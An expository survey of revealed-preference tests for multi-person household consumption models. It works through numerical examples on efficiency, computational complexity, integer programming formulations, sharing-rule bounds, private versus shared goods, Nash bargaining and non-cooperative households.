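With two goods and a single consumer, any contradiction shows up between some pair of purchases, so chains of preferences add nothing. One might expect the same for a couple with three goods, since in both cases there is one more good than there are people. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2014), in *Transitive preferences in multi-member households*, found a counterexample with four purchases: x₁ = (5, 0, 0), x₂ = (0, 5, 0), x₃ = (0, 0, 5) and x₄ = (4, 3, 1). Their prices give these costs:

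| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 | 37.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 32 |
| Day 2 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 10.9 |
| Day 3 | 1 | 10.1 | 10 | 8.86 |
| Day 4 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 12 |

On day 1 the couple spent 37.5, when any two of the other bundles would have cost at most 34.5 together. If they chose efficiently, x₁ must be one partner's favourite, say Ann's. On day 4 they spent 12, when x₁ and x₂ together would have cost 10. Ann would have been at least as happy with x₁, so Ben must prefer x₄ to x₂. On day 2 they spent 10, when x₁ and x₃ would have cost 9.5, so he must prefer x₂ to x₃. On day 3 they spent 10, when x₁ and x₄ would have cost 9.86, so he must prefer x₃ to x₄. These preferences form a cycle, and each is strict because the alternative would have left money over, so the couple can't have chosen efficiently.

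No two of Ben's preferences contradict each other, and Smeulders and colleagues prove that the couple passes a test that checks only pairs. Checking pairs is enough, however, when there are three private goods and each partner has one that only they consume, as in Chiappori's model of working hours. Each partner then consumes only two goods, their own leisure and a share of the third good, so the result for a single consumer applies to each.

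### Larger groups

The argument about favourites works for any number of people. Suppose M people made M + 1 purchases, and each bundle cost more on the day they bought it than all the others together would have cost that day. M people have at most M favourites, so at least one bundle is nobody's favourite. On the day the group bought that bundle, it could have bought everyone's favourite instead and had money left over. So the M people can't have chosen efficiently.

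The *Supplement to "The Collective Model of Household Consumption"* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2007) proves the same inequality using Afriat's inequalities and personalised prices. It also gives an example with six goods and six days that rules out five people. Each day a different good costs 14 and the others cost 1. The group buys 10 units of the expensive good and one unit of each of the others, which costs 140 + 5 = 145. At that day's prices, each of the other five days' bundles would have cost 14 + 10 + 4 = 28, or 140 in total.

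The rank of the matrix R gave a minimum number of decision makers from a household's price responses, and these inequalities can give one from a list of purchases. If the purchases are inconsistent with two people deciding efficiently but consistent with three, the household may contain a third decision maker, perhaps a teenager. It may also be a couple that doesn't decide efficiently, and we can't tell which from purchases alone.

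### Why two goods or two purchases are never enough

Showing that a couple does not decide efficiently takes at least three goods and three observed purchases. With only two goods, say coffee and bread, an economist can always suppose that Ann consumes all the coffee and Ben all the bread. Each then cares only about getting more of one good, and no purchase can contradict that preference. Any set of purchases of the two goods, at any prices, is therefore consistent with efficient decisions.

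With only two purchases, the economist can suppose that Ann consumed everything on day 1 and Ben everything on day 2. Ann then had nothing to spend on day 2, so she made no choice that could conflict with her choice on day 1. The same is true of Ben, who had nothing to spend on day 1. This reasoning works for any number of goods.

With M people, an economist can explain any purchases of M goods by assigning each person all of one good, and any M purchases by assigning each person everything bought on one day. Rejecting efficiency therefore requires at least M + 1 goods and M + 1 purchases. For example, a household observed eight times can never fail a test for eight efficient members, however erratic its purchases.

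### One person decides each day

The supposition that each partner had a day to themselves extends to longer lists of purchases. If the days can be split into two groups, one for Ann and one for Ben, so that the purchases in each group satisfy GARP, then an efficient couple could have made all of them. Ann could have decided alone and consumed everything on her days, and Ben could have done the same on his. Cherchye and colleagues call this situation-dependent dictatorship. The existence of such a split is a sufficient condition for the data to fit the collective model.

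The economist uses the dictators only to show that at least one explanation exists. The couple may not live like this, because the same purchases may also fit a couple who divide everything fairly evenly.

A dictator can still take the other person into account. The collective model requires both people to have positive Pareto weights, and Cherchye and colleagues show that one of them can still get everything. Suppose each unit of money spent on Ann or Ben gives that person one unit of utility. Ann's weight is 1 and Ben's is 0.9. The weighted sum is highest when the couple spends everything on Ann, even though Ben's utility counts for nearly as much as hers.

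Some efficient couples fail this condition. Suppose a couple buys (3, 1, 1) on day 1, (1, 3, 1) on day 2 and (1, 1, 3) on day 3, and that each day's prices equal the quantities bought that day. Each day's bundle cost 11, and either of the other two would have cost 7 at that day's prices. Any two of the purchases therefore violate GARP. At least two of the three days must fall in the same group, so two dictators can't explain the data.

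But an efficient couple can. If Ann gets everything on day 1, Ben gets everything on day 3, and they split the day-2 bundle in half, each has 5.5 to spend on day 2. Ann would have liked her day-1 bundle again, but it would have cost her 7 on day 2, as would Ben's day-3 bundle for him. Neither person contradicts an earlier or later choice, so both satisfy GARP.

### Purchases that fall between the two conditions

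If a couple's purchases break the six rules, the couple can't be efficient. Purchases that two dictators could explain are consistent with efficiency, while those that obey the rules but don't fit two dictators may or may not be. Cherchye and colleagues report that obeying the rules is enough to establish consistency with efficiency when there are at most four purchases. They use an example with seven goods and seven days to prove that it isn't always enough when there are more.

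Each day the couple buys 3 units of that day's good and 1 unit of each of the others. That day's good costs 11 on days 1 and 7. On days 2 to 6 it costs 9.9, which is one of the values the example allows. Each day the other goods cost 1 each. On days 1 and 7 the couple spends 39, and any two of the other days' bundles would together have cost 38. On days 2 to 6 the couple spends 35.7, and any two of the other days' bundles would together have cost 35.8.

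The six rules are satisfied if, as before, Ann always prefers the later bundle and Ben the earlier. Her favourite is then the day-7 bundle and his is the day-1 bundle. On the days in between, the couple was 0.1 short of affording two other bundles together, so the rules about buying two together don't apply.

The trouble appears when one looks for personalised prices on day 4. Ann prefers x₅ to x₄, so x₅ must cost at least as much as x₄ at her prices. Otherwise she could have had the bundle she prefers for less. Likewise, x₃ must cost at least as much as x₄ at Ben's prices. Ann's cost for x₅ and Ben's cost for x₃ must therefore total at least 35.7. But the two bundles together cost only 35.8 at full market prices, which leaves at most 0.1 for Ben's cost for x₅ and Ann's cost for x₃ combined. Ann must therefore bear almost the whole price of everything in x₅ and almost none of the price of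 anything in x₃.

A personalised price can depend on the good and on who consumes it, but not on the bundle. Good 1 costs 1 on day 4. Every bundle contains at least one unit of it, so at least one of its three uses (by Ann alone, by Ben alone or by both) must take at least a third of a unit. Suppose the same use takes at least a third of a unit in both x₃ and x₅. Ben's cost for x₅ can be at most 0.1 only if his price for that use is at most 0.3, which makes Ann's price at least 0.7. But her cost for x₃ can be at most 0.1 only if her price is at most 0.3. These conditions conflict, so the main use of good 1 must differ between x₃ and x₅.

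The same holds for any two bundles with at least one day between them. The bundles from days 1, 3, 5 and 7 would therefore need four different main uses of good 1, but there are only three. Every other assignment of preferences that satisfies the rules leads to the same contradiction.

This proof assumes concave utility functions, because personalised prices may not exist without them. Assuming concavity ruled out nothing for a single consumer, but it does for a couple. *An Afriat theorem for the collective model of household consumption*, by Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, drops this assumption by allowing non-convex preferences, and gives a necessary and sufficient condition called the Collective Axiom of Revealed Preference (CARP). According to Smeulders and colleagues, CARP formalises the finding that the earlier necessary conditions are also sufficient. They say the finding holds for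 convex preferences, but the seven-day example shows that it doesn't. If the couple's preferences need not be convex, an efficient couple could have made the seven purchases.

### What more data would do

Cherchye and colleagues expect the gap between the six rules and situation-dependent dictatorship to narrow as the number of purchases grows. Suppose a couple spent 100 one day. The more other purchases there are, the more likely they are to include a bundle that Ben prefers to what the couple bought that day and that would have cost very little at that day's prices, say 1. If Ann prefers a different bundle, the two bundles together must cost at least 100 at those prices, so hers must cost at least 99. If she had decided everything herself that day, GARP would have required her bundle to cost at least 100. The six rules are then almost as strict as the test for a dictator.

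This argument is informal, and Cherchye and colleagues give no rate at which the gap should close. They expect it to close faster when prices and quantities vary more and when there are more goods. The argument depends on bundles that someone prefers and that would have cost almost nothing on another day. A couple that spends about the same amount on groceries every week, at prices that move by a few percent, will rarely buy such a bundle.

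## Running the test on a computer and recovering each member's share

A longer list of purchases makes the test for a couple stricter, but also much harder to run. Whenever the couple could afford xⱼ but bought xᵢ instead, there are three possibilities: Ann prefers xᵢ, Ben does, or both do. T purchases give up to T(T − 1) comparisons between different bundles, and so up to 3 to the power T(T − 1) combinations. Three purchases give at most 3⁶ = 729 combinations, which a computer can check quickly, but eight can give 3⁵⁶, which is more than 10²⁶.

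Warshall's algorithm avoids this kind of search for a single consumer, but a similar shortcut is unlikely to exist for a couple. In *Revealed preference tests of collectively rational consumption behavior*, Talla Nobibon, Cherchye and colleagues (2015) studied the case in which all goods are private and Ann and Ben each care only about their own consumption. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether each day's purchases can be split between the two so that Ann's part and Ben's part each satisfy GARP.

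A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the solution is a split of the purchases, and checking it means running the GARP test twice. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly convert every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For one consumer, the GARP test takes time proportional only to the square of the number of purchases. For couples, Talla Nobibon and colleagues expect the running time of any method to rise sharply as the number of purchases grows.

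The theorem concerns the hardest cases, and real data may be easier. The proof also uses as many goods as purchases, so it doesn't settle how hard the problem is when there are many purchases but only three or four goods.

Other versions of the test are hard too. Talla Nobibon and Spieksma proved in 2010 that checking the six rules for a couple is NP-complete, and Deb proved the same in 2011 for situation-dependent dictatorship. Chains of preferences cause much of the difficulty. Smeulders and colleagues found fast algorithms for the six rules and for dictatorship when chains are left out of the test, but with private goods the problem is NP-complete even without chains.

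### The test as a list of inequalities

In *The revealed preference approach to collective consumption behavior*, Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007) wrote the private-goods test as a mixed-integer linear programme, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns can take any value and others must be 0 or 1. Standard software can solve such programmes. The inequalities are linear, unlike those of the general model, because Ann and Ben both pay the known market prices.

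Let aₜ be the part of the day-t bundle that Ann consumes and bₜ the part that Ben consumes. Let yₜ be the couple's budget that day. For each pair of days, the unknown hₛₜ is 1 if Ann prefers her day-s bundle to her day-t bundle, and 0 otherwise. The programme for Ann has five lines:

1. aₜ + bₜ = xₜ, with no negative quantities. The two parts add up to what the couple bought.
2. hₛₜ is 0 or 1.
3. hₛᵤ + hᵤₜ ≤ 1 + hₛₜ. If Ann prefers s to u and u to t, she also prefers s to t.
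4. pₛ·aₛ − pₛ·aₜ < Mₛhₛₜ, where Mₛ is a number slightly larger than the budget yₛ. If Ann could have afforded her day-t bundle on day s, the left side is zero or more, so hₛₜ must be 1.
5. pₜ·aₜ − pₜ·aₛ ≤ yₜ(1 − hₛₜ). If Ann prefers her day-s bundle, it must have cost at least as much on day t as she spent that day.

Line 4 holds automatically when hₛₜ is 1, and line 5 holds automatically when hₛₜ is 0. The same lines apply to Ben, with his own quantities and preferences. Cherchye and colleagues set Mₛ equal to the budget. This rules out giving Ann everything on day s and nothing on day t, because the left side of line 4 then equals the budget. Talla Nobibon and colleagues avoid this problem by adding 1 to the budget.

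The couple passes if some set of numbers satisfies every line, and fails otherwise. Those numbers describe one way the couple could have divided their purchases. The software fixes the 0-or-1 unknowns a few at a time. As soon as the remaining lines can't all be satisfied, it drops every combination that shares those fixed values, so it doesn't try each one.

### Setting it up for three purchases

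The following data have the same pattern as an example of Cherchye and colleagues. On each of three days a couple buys one unit of a different good, and the bundles cost:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 | 22 | 20 | 1 |
| Day 2 | 20 | 22 | 1 |
| Day 3 | 11 | 11 | 20 |

Any two of these purchases violate GARP, so neither a single consumer nor two dictators can explain them.

Because each bundle is a single unit, Ann's part is just a fraction of it: a₁, a₂ or a₃. Lines 4 and 5 become:

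| Unknown | Line 4 | Line 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h₁₂ | 22a₁ − 20a₂ < 23h₁₂ | 22a₂ − 20a₁ ≤ 22(1 − h₁₂) |
| h₁₃ | 22a₁ − a₃ < 23h₁₃ | 20a₃ − 11a₁ ≤ 20(1 − h₁₃) |
| h₂₁ | 22a₂ − 20a₁ < 23h₂₁ | 22a₁ − 20a₂ ≤ 22(1 − h₂₁) |
| h₂₃ | 22a₂ − a₃ < 23h₂₃ | 20a₃ − 11a₂ ≤ 20(1 − h₂₃) |
| h₃₁ | 20a₃ − 11a₁ < 21h₃₁ | 22a₁ − a₃ ≤ 22(1 − h₃₁) |
| h₃₂ | 20a₃ − 11a₂ < 21h₃₂ | 22a₂ − a₃ ≤ 22(1 − h₃₂) |

Ben's lines have 1 minus the fraction wherever Ann's have the fraction. Each person also has six lines for chains, such as h₁₃ + h₃₂ ≤ 1 + h₁₂. The whole programme has three unknown fractions and twelve unknowns that must be 0 or 1.

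One solution gives Ann everything on day 1, nothing on day 2 and half on day 3. She then prefers day 1 to day 3 and day 3 to day 2, and Ben has the opposite order. On day 3 each spends 10, but Ann's favourite bundle (day 1) and Ben's (day 2) would each have cost them 11 that day, so the couple passes the test.

### Leaving out purchases that don't matter

*Nonparametric tests of collectively rational consumption behavior* (Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, 2008) gives a similar programme for the general model. It checks the six rules, which concern only who prefers what, so every unknown is 0 or 1. Testing the couple in the previous section whose three purchases failed the test takes 18 unknowns, nine for each person.

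Before solving the programme, researchers shorten the list of purchases to those that lie on a loop of preferences that violates GARP for the household as a whole. For any other purchase, assuming that Ann and Ben both have the preferences the household revealed cannot lead to a contradiction. The computer then sorts the remaining purchases into non-overlapping groups and tests each group separately. Because the work grows quickly with the length of the list, testing three groups of five is much faster than testing fifteen purchases together.

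Cherchye and colleagues tried this on 200 artificial data sets of 40 purchases. Each set combined eight purchases from each of five Russian couples and treated them as the purchases of one couple with fixed tastes. On average, about 15 of the 40 purchases mattered, and the largest group had about nine. The computer reached an answer within an hour for 197 of the sets, typically in about 15 seconds, though one took 43 minutes. The time depended heavily on how often the data violated GARP. In artificial data built to contain as many restrictions as possible, testing 10 purchases took 7 seconds, 15 took 74 seconds and 20 took 432 seconds.

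They tested 1,000 random samples of 10 or 15 purchases from each of the three sets without an answer. A failure in any sample would have proved that the whole set fails, since adding purchases can't remove a contradiction. Every sample passed, but the full sets could still fail because a contradiction may need more than 15 purchases.

This kind of filtering isn't reliable when the economist knows who consumed some of the goods, because Ann's own purchases can violate GARP even if the household's total purchases don't.

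### Replacing chains with numbers

In the private-goods programme, most of the lines are there to enforce chains. With 100 purchases, there are almost two million of them, since each person needs a line for every ordered set of three different days. Talla Nobibon and colleagues replaced them with something much shorter. They gave each person a number Uₜ between 0 and 1 for each day, and added two lines for each pair of days:

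Uₛ − Uₜ < hₛₜ and hₛₜ − 1 ≤ Uₛ − Uₜ.

Together, these make hₛₜ equal to 1 exactly when Uₛ ≥ Uₜ. If Uₛ ≥ Uᵤ and Uᵤ ≥ Uₜ, then Uₛ ≥ Uₜ, so the programme no longer needs separate lines for chains. For 100 purchases, about 80,000 lines remain.

To show that such numbers exist whenever a person satisfies GARP, they draw a graph of that person's preferences. Each purchase is a point, and an arrow runs from s to t if the person could have afforded the day-t bundle on day s. As in the fast test for a single consumer, GARP holds if every arrow within a group of interconnected points is a tie (both bundles cost the same on day s). They then number the groups so that no arrow leads to a higher-numbered group, and divide each group's number by the number of purchases to get Uₜ for the points in that group.

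They tested the new programme on a Dutch survey of working couples without children, covering 1995 to 2005. The three goods were her leisure, his leisure and the couple's other consumption. They drew random sets of couples and treated each set as a list of purchases by a single couple. The new programme could handle sets two to three times as large as the old one. It solved sets of up to 120 purchases within ten minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. For a stricter version of the axiom, which also forbids loops of ties between different bundles, the limit was 60 purchases. They describe exact methods as practical for up to 100 to 150 purchases.

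### Searching without a guarantee

For longer lists, Talla Nobibon and colleagues use simulated annealing, a method that looks for a good split by trial and error. It starts with some division of the purchases and counts the arrows that violate GARP in Ann's and Ben's graphs. If the count is zero, the couple passes. Otherwise the computer tries another split, chosen either at random or to remove one of those arrows. It always keeps a split with fewer violations. To avoid getting stuck at a split that every small change makes worse, it sometimes keeps one with more violations, but less and less often as the search goes on.

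The hard part is choosing which comparisons should hold for each person. Once they are chosen, an ordinary linear programme can find quantities to match, so removing an arrow is quick.

The search ends with either "yes" or "undecided". A "yes" proves that a split exists, because the search also returns one that anyone can check. "Undecided" may mean that no split exists or that the search missed one, so it doesn't prove that a couple is inefficient. Proving inefficiency requires an exact method or a contradiction that holds for every possible split.

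The search rarely missed a split. In one collection of tests with up to 100 purchases each, it failed to find one in 28 of the 10,724 cases where the exact method did. Its miss rate on sets too large for the exact method is unknown, because the same check can't be run. The search solved sets of up to 300 purchases within half an hour. With no time limit, it found a split for the whole sample of more than 500 couples. It's hard to believe that 500 couples all have the same two sets of tastes, so this result is more likely to reflect how lenient the test is.

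### How much each person gets

The same programme can also show how the couple might have divided their budget. The solver finds the solution in which Ann spends the most on a given day, and then the one in which she spends the least. If the model is right, her true share must lie between the two.

In the three-purchase example, Ann prefers day 1 to day 3, so on day 3 she can't have spent more than her day-1 bundle would have cost, which is at most 11. Ben prefers day 2 to day 3, so he can't have spent more than 11 either. Since they spent 20 between them that day, the economist can infer, without any information on who consumed what, that each spent between 9 and 11.

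Ben must prefer his part of the day-3 bundle to what he got on day 1. That part is at most 11/20 of a unit, which would have cost him 0.55 on day 1, so he had at most 0.55 of the 22 and Ann had the rest. But swapping their names throughout would leave the purchases the same, so without more information, Ann's share on day 1 could be near 0 or near 22. The programme's lower and upper bounds are therefore 0 and 22. If the economist knows that she had more than Ben that day, the lower bound rises to 21.45.

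Such knowledge can also lead to a rejection. If the economist assumes that each partner always gets at least a tenth of the budget, no division fits these purchases.

### Knowing who consumed what

An assignable quantity is an amount of a good that the economist knows a particular person consumed. Clothing is a common example because surveys often list men's and women's clothes separately. Each assignable quantity adds a constraint to the programme that sets a minimum for that person's part. If Ann wore three new shirts, aₜ must contain at least three shirts. If a woman appears in the data before and after her husband's death, the economist can assign her everything she bought after it, provided her tastes haven't changed.

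Cherchye and colleagues illustrate the effect with two purchases of three goods. On day 1, at prices (4, 5, 1), the couple buys (4, 2, 2) for 28. On day 2 they buy (2, 4, 2), which would have cost 30 on day 1, so we can't infer anyone's preferences on day 1 from the totals. But suppose we know that the wife consumed 3 units of the first good on day 1, worth 12, and that her husband consumed at least (1, 3, 0) on day 2. Then she had at most (1, 1, 2) on day 2, which would have cost 11 on day 1. She could have afforded it then, so she must prefer what she had on day 1.

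With enough of this information, two purchases can be sufficient to reject efficiency, whereas at least three are needed with totals alone. In the first example with bread and coffee, it would be enough to know that Ann consumed everything on both days, because her own choices would then violate GARP.

In the three-purchase example, knowing that Ann had at least half of the day-3 bundle narrows the possible range of her share that day from 9–11 to 10–11. If a diary showed that she had 0.6 of it, worth 12, the couple would fail the test.

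### Bounds for Dutch couples

In their 2012 study of the sharing rule, Cherchye and colleagues estimated bounds on the woman's share of full income for 211 working couples in a 2009 Dutch survey. Full income includes the value of both partners' free time at their hourly wages. Even without any theory, the woman's share must be at least the value of her own leisure, and at most that plus everything the couple spent on consumption. These bounds were 36.3 percentage points apart on average. Adding the revealed-preference conditions reduced the average gap to 11.5 points, and half of the couples had a gap of about 5 points or less.

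The lower bound on the woman's share averaged 43.2 percent and the upper bound 54.7 percent, so an equal split is possible for the typical couple. Some couples were far from an equal split, with one woman's share between 22.1 and 25.6 percent and another's between 76.3 and 83.1 percent. Women who earned more relative to their partners tended to have higher bounds.

Unequal sharing also affects estimates of poverty. Cherchye and colleagues found that 4.3 percent of the couples had a full income below the poverty line, which was 60 percent of the median. Between 8.5 and 21.3 percent of individuals had a share below half of that line.

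The survey recorded only one choice per couple, so the researchers could not use the integer programme on each couple's purchases. Instead, they estimated how working hours and consumption vary with wages and income across all the couples, and used these estimates to predict what each couple would choose in other situations. They then searched the predictions for pairs of situations that limit each partner's share, as days 1 and 2 limit the shares on day 3 in the example. This gives many more comparisons, but the bounds depend on how well other couples' choices predict a given couple's. The bounds also leave out the error in the estimates, which could be large with only 211 couples.

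The results also depended on what the researchers assumed about the goods. They treated each partner's leisure as private and assignable, and left open whether the rest of the couple's consumption was private or shared. Without the assumption about leisure, the bounds were too wide to be useful. When the researchers assumed that the rest of consumption was also private, the data were inconsistent with the model.

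## Narrower models: private goods, shared goods, Nash bargaining and non-cooperation

Each added assumption makes a model easier to contradict, as with the Dutch couples. An economist who adds assumptions one at a time can learn more about a household than whether it is efficient.

Extra assumptions can also make the test easier to run. If all goods are private and each person cares only about their own consumption, the only unknown is how the quantities are divided. If all goods are public, Ann and Ben both consume the whole bundle, and only their personalised prices are unknown. For both cases, Cherchye and colleagues give a mixed-integer programme that tests the model exactly, rather than testing only the six rules.

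### Private goods or shared goods

Chiappori and Ekeland's proof that demand functions can't show which goods a household shares works only close to a given set of prices, as they point out in *Characterizing Group Behavior* (2005), an early version of their 2006 paper. At very different prices, a model in which the household shares everything might have to assume different tastes to explain the same demand function. They did not investigate this, but they strongly suspected that their construction would not extend to all prices.

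Cherchye, De Rock and Platino (2010), in *Private versus public consumption within groups*, showed that an economist can sometimes tell private goods from shared ones with a short list of purchases. In their first example, a couple buys x₁ = (5, 2, 2), x₂ = (2, 5, 2) and x₃ = (2, 2, 5), and the bundles cost:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At day-1 prices (4, 1, 1) | 24 | 15 | 15 |
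| At day-2 prices (1, 4, 1) | 15 | 24 | 15 |
| At day-3 prices (1, 1, 4) | 15 | 15 | 24 |

An efficient couple with only private goods could have made these purchases. Suppose Ann gets everything on day 1, Ben gets everything on day 3, and they split the day-2 bundle in half. On day 2 each has 12 to spend, but Ann's day-1 bundle and Ben's day-3 bundle would each have cost 15, so both people satisfy GARP. The purchases also fit the general model, because the private-goods model is a special case of it.

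Suppose that Ann and Ben share everything. On day 1 they could have bought x₂ and had 9 left over, so at least one of them prefers x₁ to x₂. On day 2 they could have bought x₁ and had 9 left over, so at least one prefers x₂ to x₁. These must be different people. The same is true for every pair of bundles, so Ben's ranking is the reverse of Ann's, and the same bundle comes second for both.

Suppose that bundle is x₂, and Ann likes x₁ best and Ben likes x₃ best. On day 2 they could have bought (5, 2, 5), which contains everything in both x₁ and x₃, for 18. By sharing it, each would have been at least as well off as with their favourite, and they would have had 6 left. A couple who share everything therefore can't have chosen x₂ efficiently. The same argument applies if that bundle is x₁ or x₃ instead.

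With private goods, the couple would have needed x₁ for Ann and a separate x₃ for Ben. Together the bundles would have cost 30 on day 2, but the couple had only 24.

Cherchye and colleagues prove the same thing with personalised prices. Compared with x₂, x₁ has three more units of good 1 and three fewer of good 2. Since Ann prefers x₁, it must cost at least as much as x₂ at her day-2 prices, so she would pay no more for a unit of good 2 than for a unit of good 1. Good 1 costs 1 that day, so she would pay at most 1 for a unit of good 2. The same comparison between x₂ and x₃ shows that Ben would also pay at most 1. Their prices for good 2 therefore add up to at most 2, but they must add up to its full price of 4.

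### Purchases that only sharing can explain

In the second example, the couple buys one unit of a different good on each of four days. The good they buy costs 7 that day, and the other three cost 4 each. As before, Ann and Ben must rank the four days in opposite orders. Suppose Ann prefers earlier days and Ben prefers later ones.

If the goods are private, this leads to a contradiction:

1. On day 3, Ben would rather have had what he got on day 4. That was at most one unit, which would have cost at most 4, so he had at most 4 to spend on day 3.
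2. Ann therefore had at least 3 of the 7.
3. She would rather have had what she got on day 2, so on day 3 it must have cost more than 3. At 4 a unit, she must have had more than three quarters of a unit on day 2.
4. On day 2 that good cost 7 a unit, so Ann spent more than 5.25. She could have bought what she got on day 1, which she liked better, for at most 4.

If the couple shares everything, both enjoy the whole unit every day, and the purchases fit the model. On day 2, for example, Ann and Ben might each be willing to pay 3.5 for the good they bought. Ann would pay the full 4 for the day-1 good, and Ben would pay the full 4 for the day-3 or day-4 good. At each person's own prices, the alternatives they prefer cost more than the good the couple bought.

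At least four purchases are needed to separate the all-private model from the general one. Suppose a couple makes three purchases that fit the general model. On at least one day, they must have spent less than their other two bundles together would have cost. The economist can assign everything bought on one of the other days to Ann and everything bought on the other to Ben. The remaining bundle can then be split so that each person's share costs less than the bundle assigned entirely to them would have cost that day, as in the first example. The three purchases therefore also fit the all-private model. Three purchases can be enough to reject the all-public model, and three goods are enough to separate all three models.

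Many households presumably share some goods and not others. Economists can test a mixed model by using market prices for private goods, such as food, and personalised prices for shared goods, such as heating. Cherchye and colleagues suggest running such a test before relying on any assumption about which goods a household shares.

### Why the two results differ

Cherchye and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Chiappori and Ekeland to the range of prices. In their first example, the price of each good varies between 1 and 4, and the preferences of the same two people have to account for all the purchases. An analysis near a single set of prices doesn't have to reconcile choices made at such different prices.

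They also consider it crucial that preferences are convex, meaning that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes. In their 2010 Afriat theorem for couples, which doesn't assume convexity, Cherchye and colleagues reached the same conclusion as Chiappori and Ekeland.

However, neither argument above about Ann and Ben's rankings uses convexity. Both assume only that extra goods never make anyone worse off and that people can always find a use for leftover money. The 2010 paper also found that the first assumption has testable consequences when all goods are shared. Its conclusion about private and shared goods therefore probably depends on dropping more than convexity.

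### Nash bargaining

Efficiency leaves open how a couple divides what they have. The most common way to fill this gap is the bargaining solution that John Nash proposed in 1950. It starts from a disagreement point, also called a threat point, which is what each person would have if they failed to agree. For a married couple, this might be life after a divorce. Let U be Ann's utility under the agreement and U⁰ her utility without one, and let V and V⁰ be the same for Ben. The couple chooses the affordable outcome that maximises the product of their gains,

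(U − U⁰)(V − V⁰).

Nash proved that his bargaining rule is the only efficient one that treats the two people alike, gives the same outcome if someone's utility is measured on a different scale, and gives the same outcome if options the couple wouldn't have chosen are taken away.

Suppose Ann and Ben have 20 to spend together, and each unit of money gives either of them one unit of utility. If they disagreed, Ann would have 6 and Ben 4. The product of their gains over these amounts is highest when each gains 5, so Nash bargaining gives Ann 11 and Ben 9. Efficiency alone would allow any split of the 20.

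More generally, let λ be the utility Ann gets from an extra unit of money and κ the utility Ben gets. Moving a little money from Ann to Ben lowers her gain at the rate λ and raises his at the rate κ. At the maximum, such a move leaves the product unchanged, which requires

λ/κ = (U − U⁰)/(V − V⁰).

The left side is Ben's Pareto weight. In an efficient couple, this weight can be any positive number on any day, but under Nash bargaining it must equal the ratio of the two gains.

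Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2011), in *Nash bargained consumption decisions*, turned this into a revealed-preference test. The test requires data on what each person consumed under the agreement and what each would have consumed without one. The data pass if there are numbers for utility and the value of money that satisfy Afriat's inequalities for both people in both situations, make both gains positive, and satisfy the ratio condition on every day.

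The ratio condition is not linear, so the study uses two easier tests, one stricter than the condition and one looser. Both use a grid of nine possible values for the ratio. The strict test requires the ratio to equal one of these values each day. The loose test only requires the two sides of the equation to fall in the same interval of the grid. Data that pass the strict test fit Nash bargaining, and data that fail the loose test do not.

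### An experiment with drinks and snacks

The researchers created disagreement points in a laboratory at the University of Leuven. They asked 116 first-year students to choose a favourite drink and snack, and then to divide a budget of tokens between the two in nine situations, which combined three sets of prices with different budgets. They then paired the students at random. Each pair faced the same prices, with their combined budgets plus 10 tokens, and had to agree on how much of each good each student would get. If either student preferred to default, both kept what they had chosen alone. The students knew that they would receive one of their choices at the end.

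The analysis covers only the 48 of 58 pairs that reached agreement every time. This table gives the share of these pairs that passed each test and, in brackets, the share of randomly generated choices that passed. The lower rows allow for small mistakes by using a cut-off like that of the CCEI. Where the strict and loose tests gave different results, the table shows both.

| Cut-off | Efficiency | Nash bargaining |
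| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no mistakes) | 77% (16%) | 25–27% (0%) |
| 0.95 | 96% (34%) | 75% (0%) |
| 0.90 | 96% (56%) | 92% (2–4%) |

Only about a quarter of the pairs fit Nash bargaining exactly, but nearly all the pairs fit it at a cut-off of 0.90, where random choices almost never did. Slightly more pairs fit efficiency at that cut-off, but so did more than half of the random choices. Cherchye and colleagues regard these results as strong support for Nash bargaining.

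The support for Nash bargaining is weaker than it looks. Leaving out the ten pairs that failed to agree at least once favours any theory in which people always agree. Random choice is also an easy benchmark to outperform. The researchers left other bargaining rules, such as one that equalises the two gains, for later work, so the experiment doesn't show that Nash's rule describes the students better than another sensible rule would.

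### When nobody observes the disagreement point

Household surveys rarely record what a couple would do if they failed to agree. Without that information, Nash bargaining adds no testable restriction beyond efficiency, even if the economist knows exactly what each person consumed. For any efficient choices, one can suppose that Ann's gain each day was some small number times λ and that Ben's was the same number times κ, which satisfies the ratio condition.

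Cherchye and colleagues show two ways around this. The economist can assume that each person's utility without an agreement stays the same over the period, so the same two numbers have to fit the data from every day. Alternatively, an economist who knows how much money each person would have after a split, perhaps from divorce law, can work out what that implies about their utility at different prices. Either test can reject some efficient choices, but both still require data on what each person consumed.

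### Households that don't cooperate

In a non-cooperative household, Ann and Ben each decide what to buy, taking the other's purchases as given. If all goods are private and each cares only about their own consumption, the outcome is still efficient, as it is under a sharing rule. When they buy shared goods, each ignores the benefit to the other.

In the earlier example, heating costs 10 a unit, and an efficient couple buys it until Ann would pay only 6 for another unit and Ben 4. If they don't cooperate, Ann pays the full price and stops buying when another unit is worth 10 to her. If Ben would still pay 4, that unit is worth 14 to the couple, so they have too little heating.

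Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2010), in *Revealed preference analysis of noncooperative household consumption*, found that the revealed-preference test for a non-cooperative household differs from the cooperative test in one condition. The market price of a shared good must equal the larger of the amounts the two members would pay for it, whereas in the cooperative test it must equal the sum of those amounts.

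Neither model is a special case of the other. The four purchases that cost 7 fit a cooperative couple who share everything, but not a non-cooperative one. In the non-cooperative model, one person each day must value the good bought that day at the full 7, and nobody values any other good at more than its price of 4. That person therefore prefers that day's bundle to every other bundle. With four days and two people, this must happen to the same person at least twice, so they would have to prefer each of two bundles to the other, which is a contradiction. Cherchye and colleagues also give an example in which the purchases fit only the non-cooperative model.

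Tests on estimated price responses can't separate the models in this way. Lechene and Preston showed that the rank of the matrix R can be as high as the number of shared goods in a non-cooperative couple, but is at most one in a cooperative couple. So if the couple shares at least one good, any price responses that pass the cooperative test also pass the non-cooperative one.

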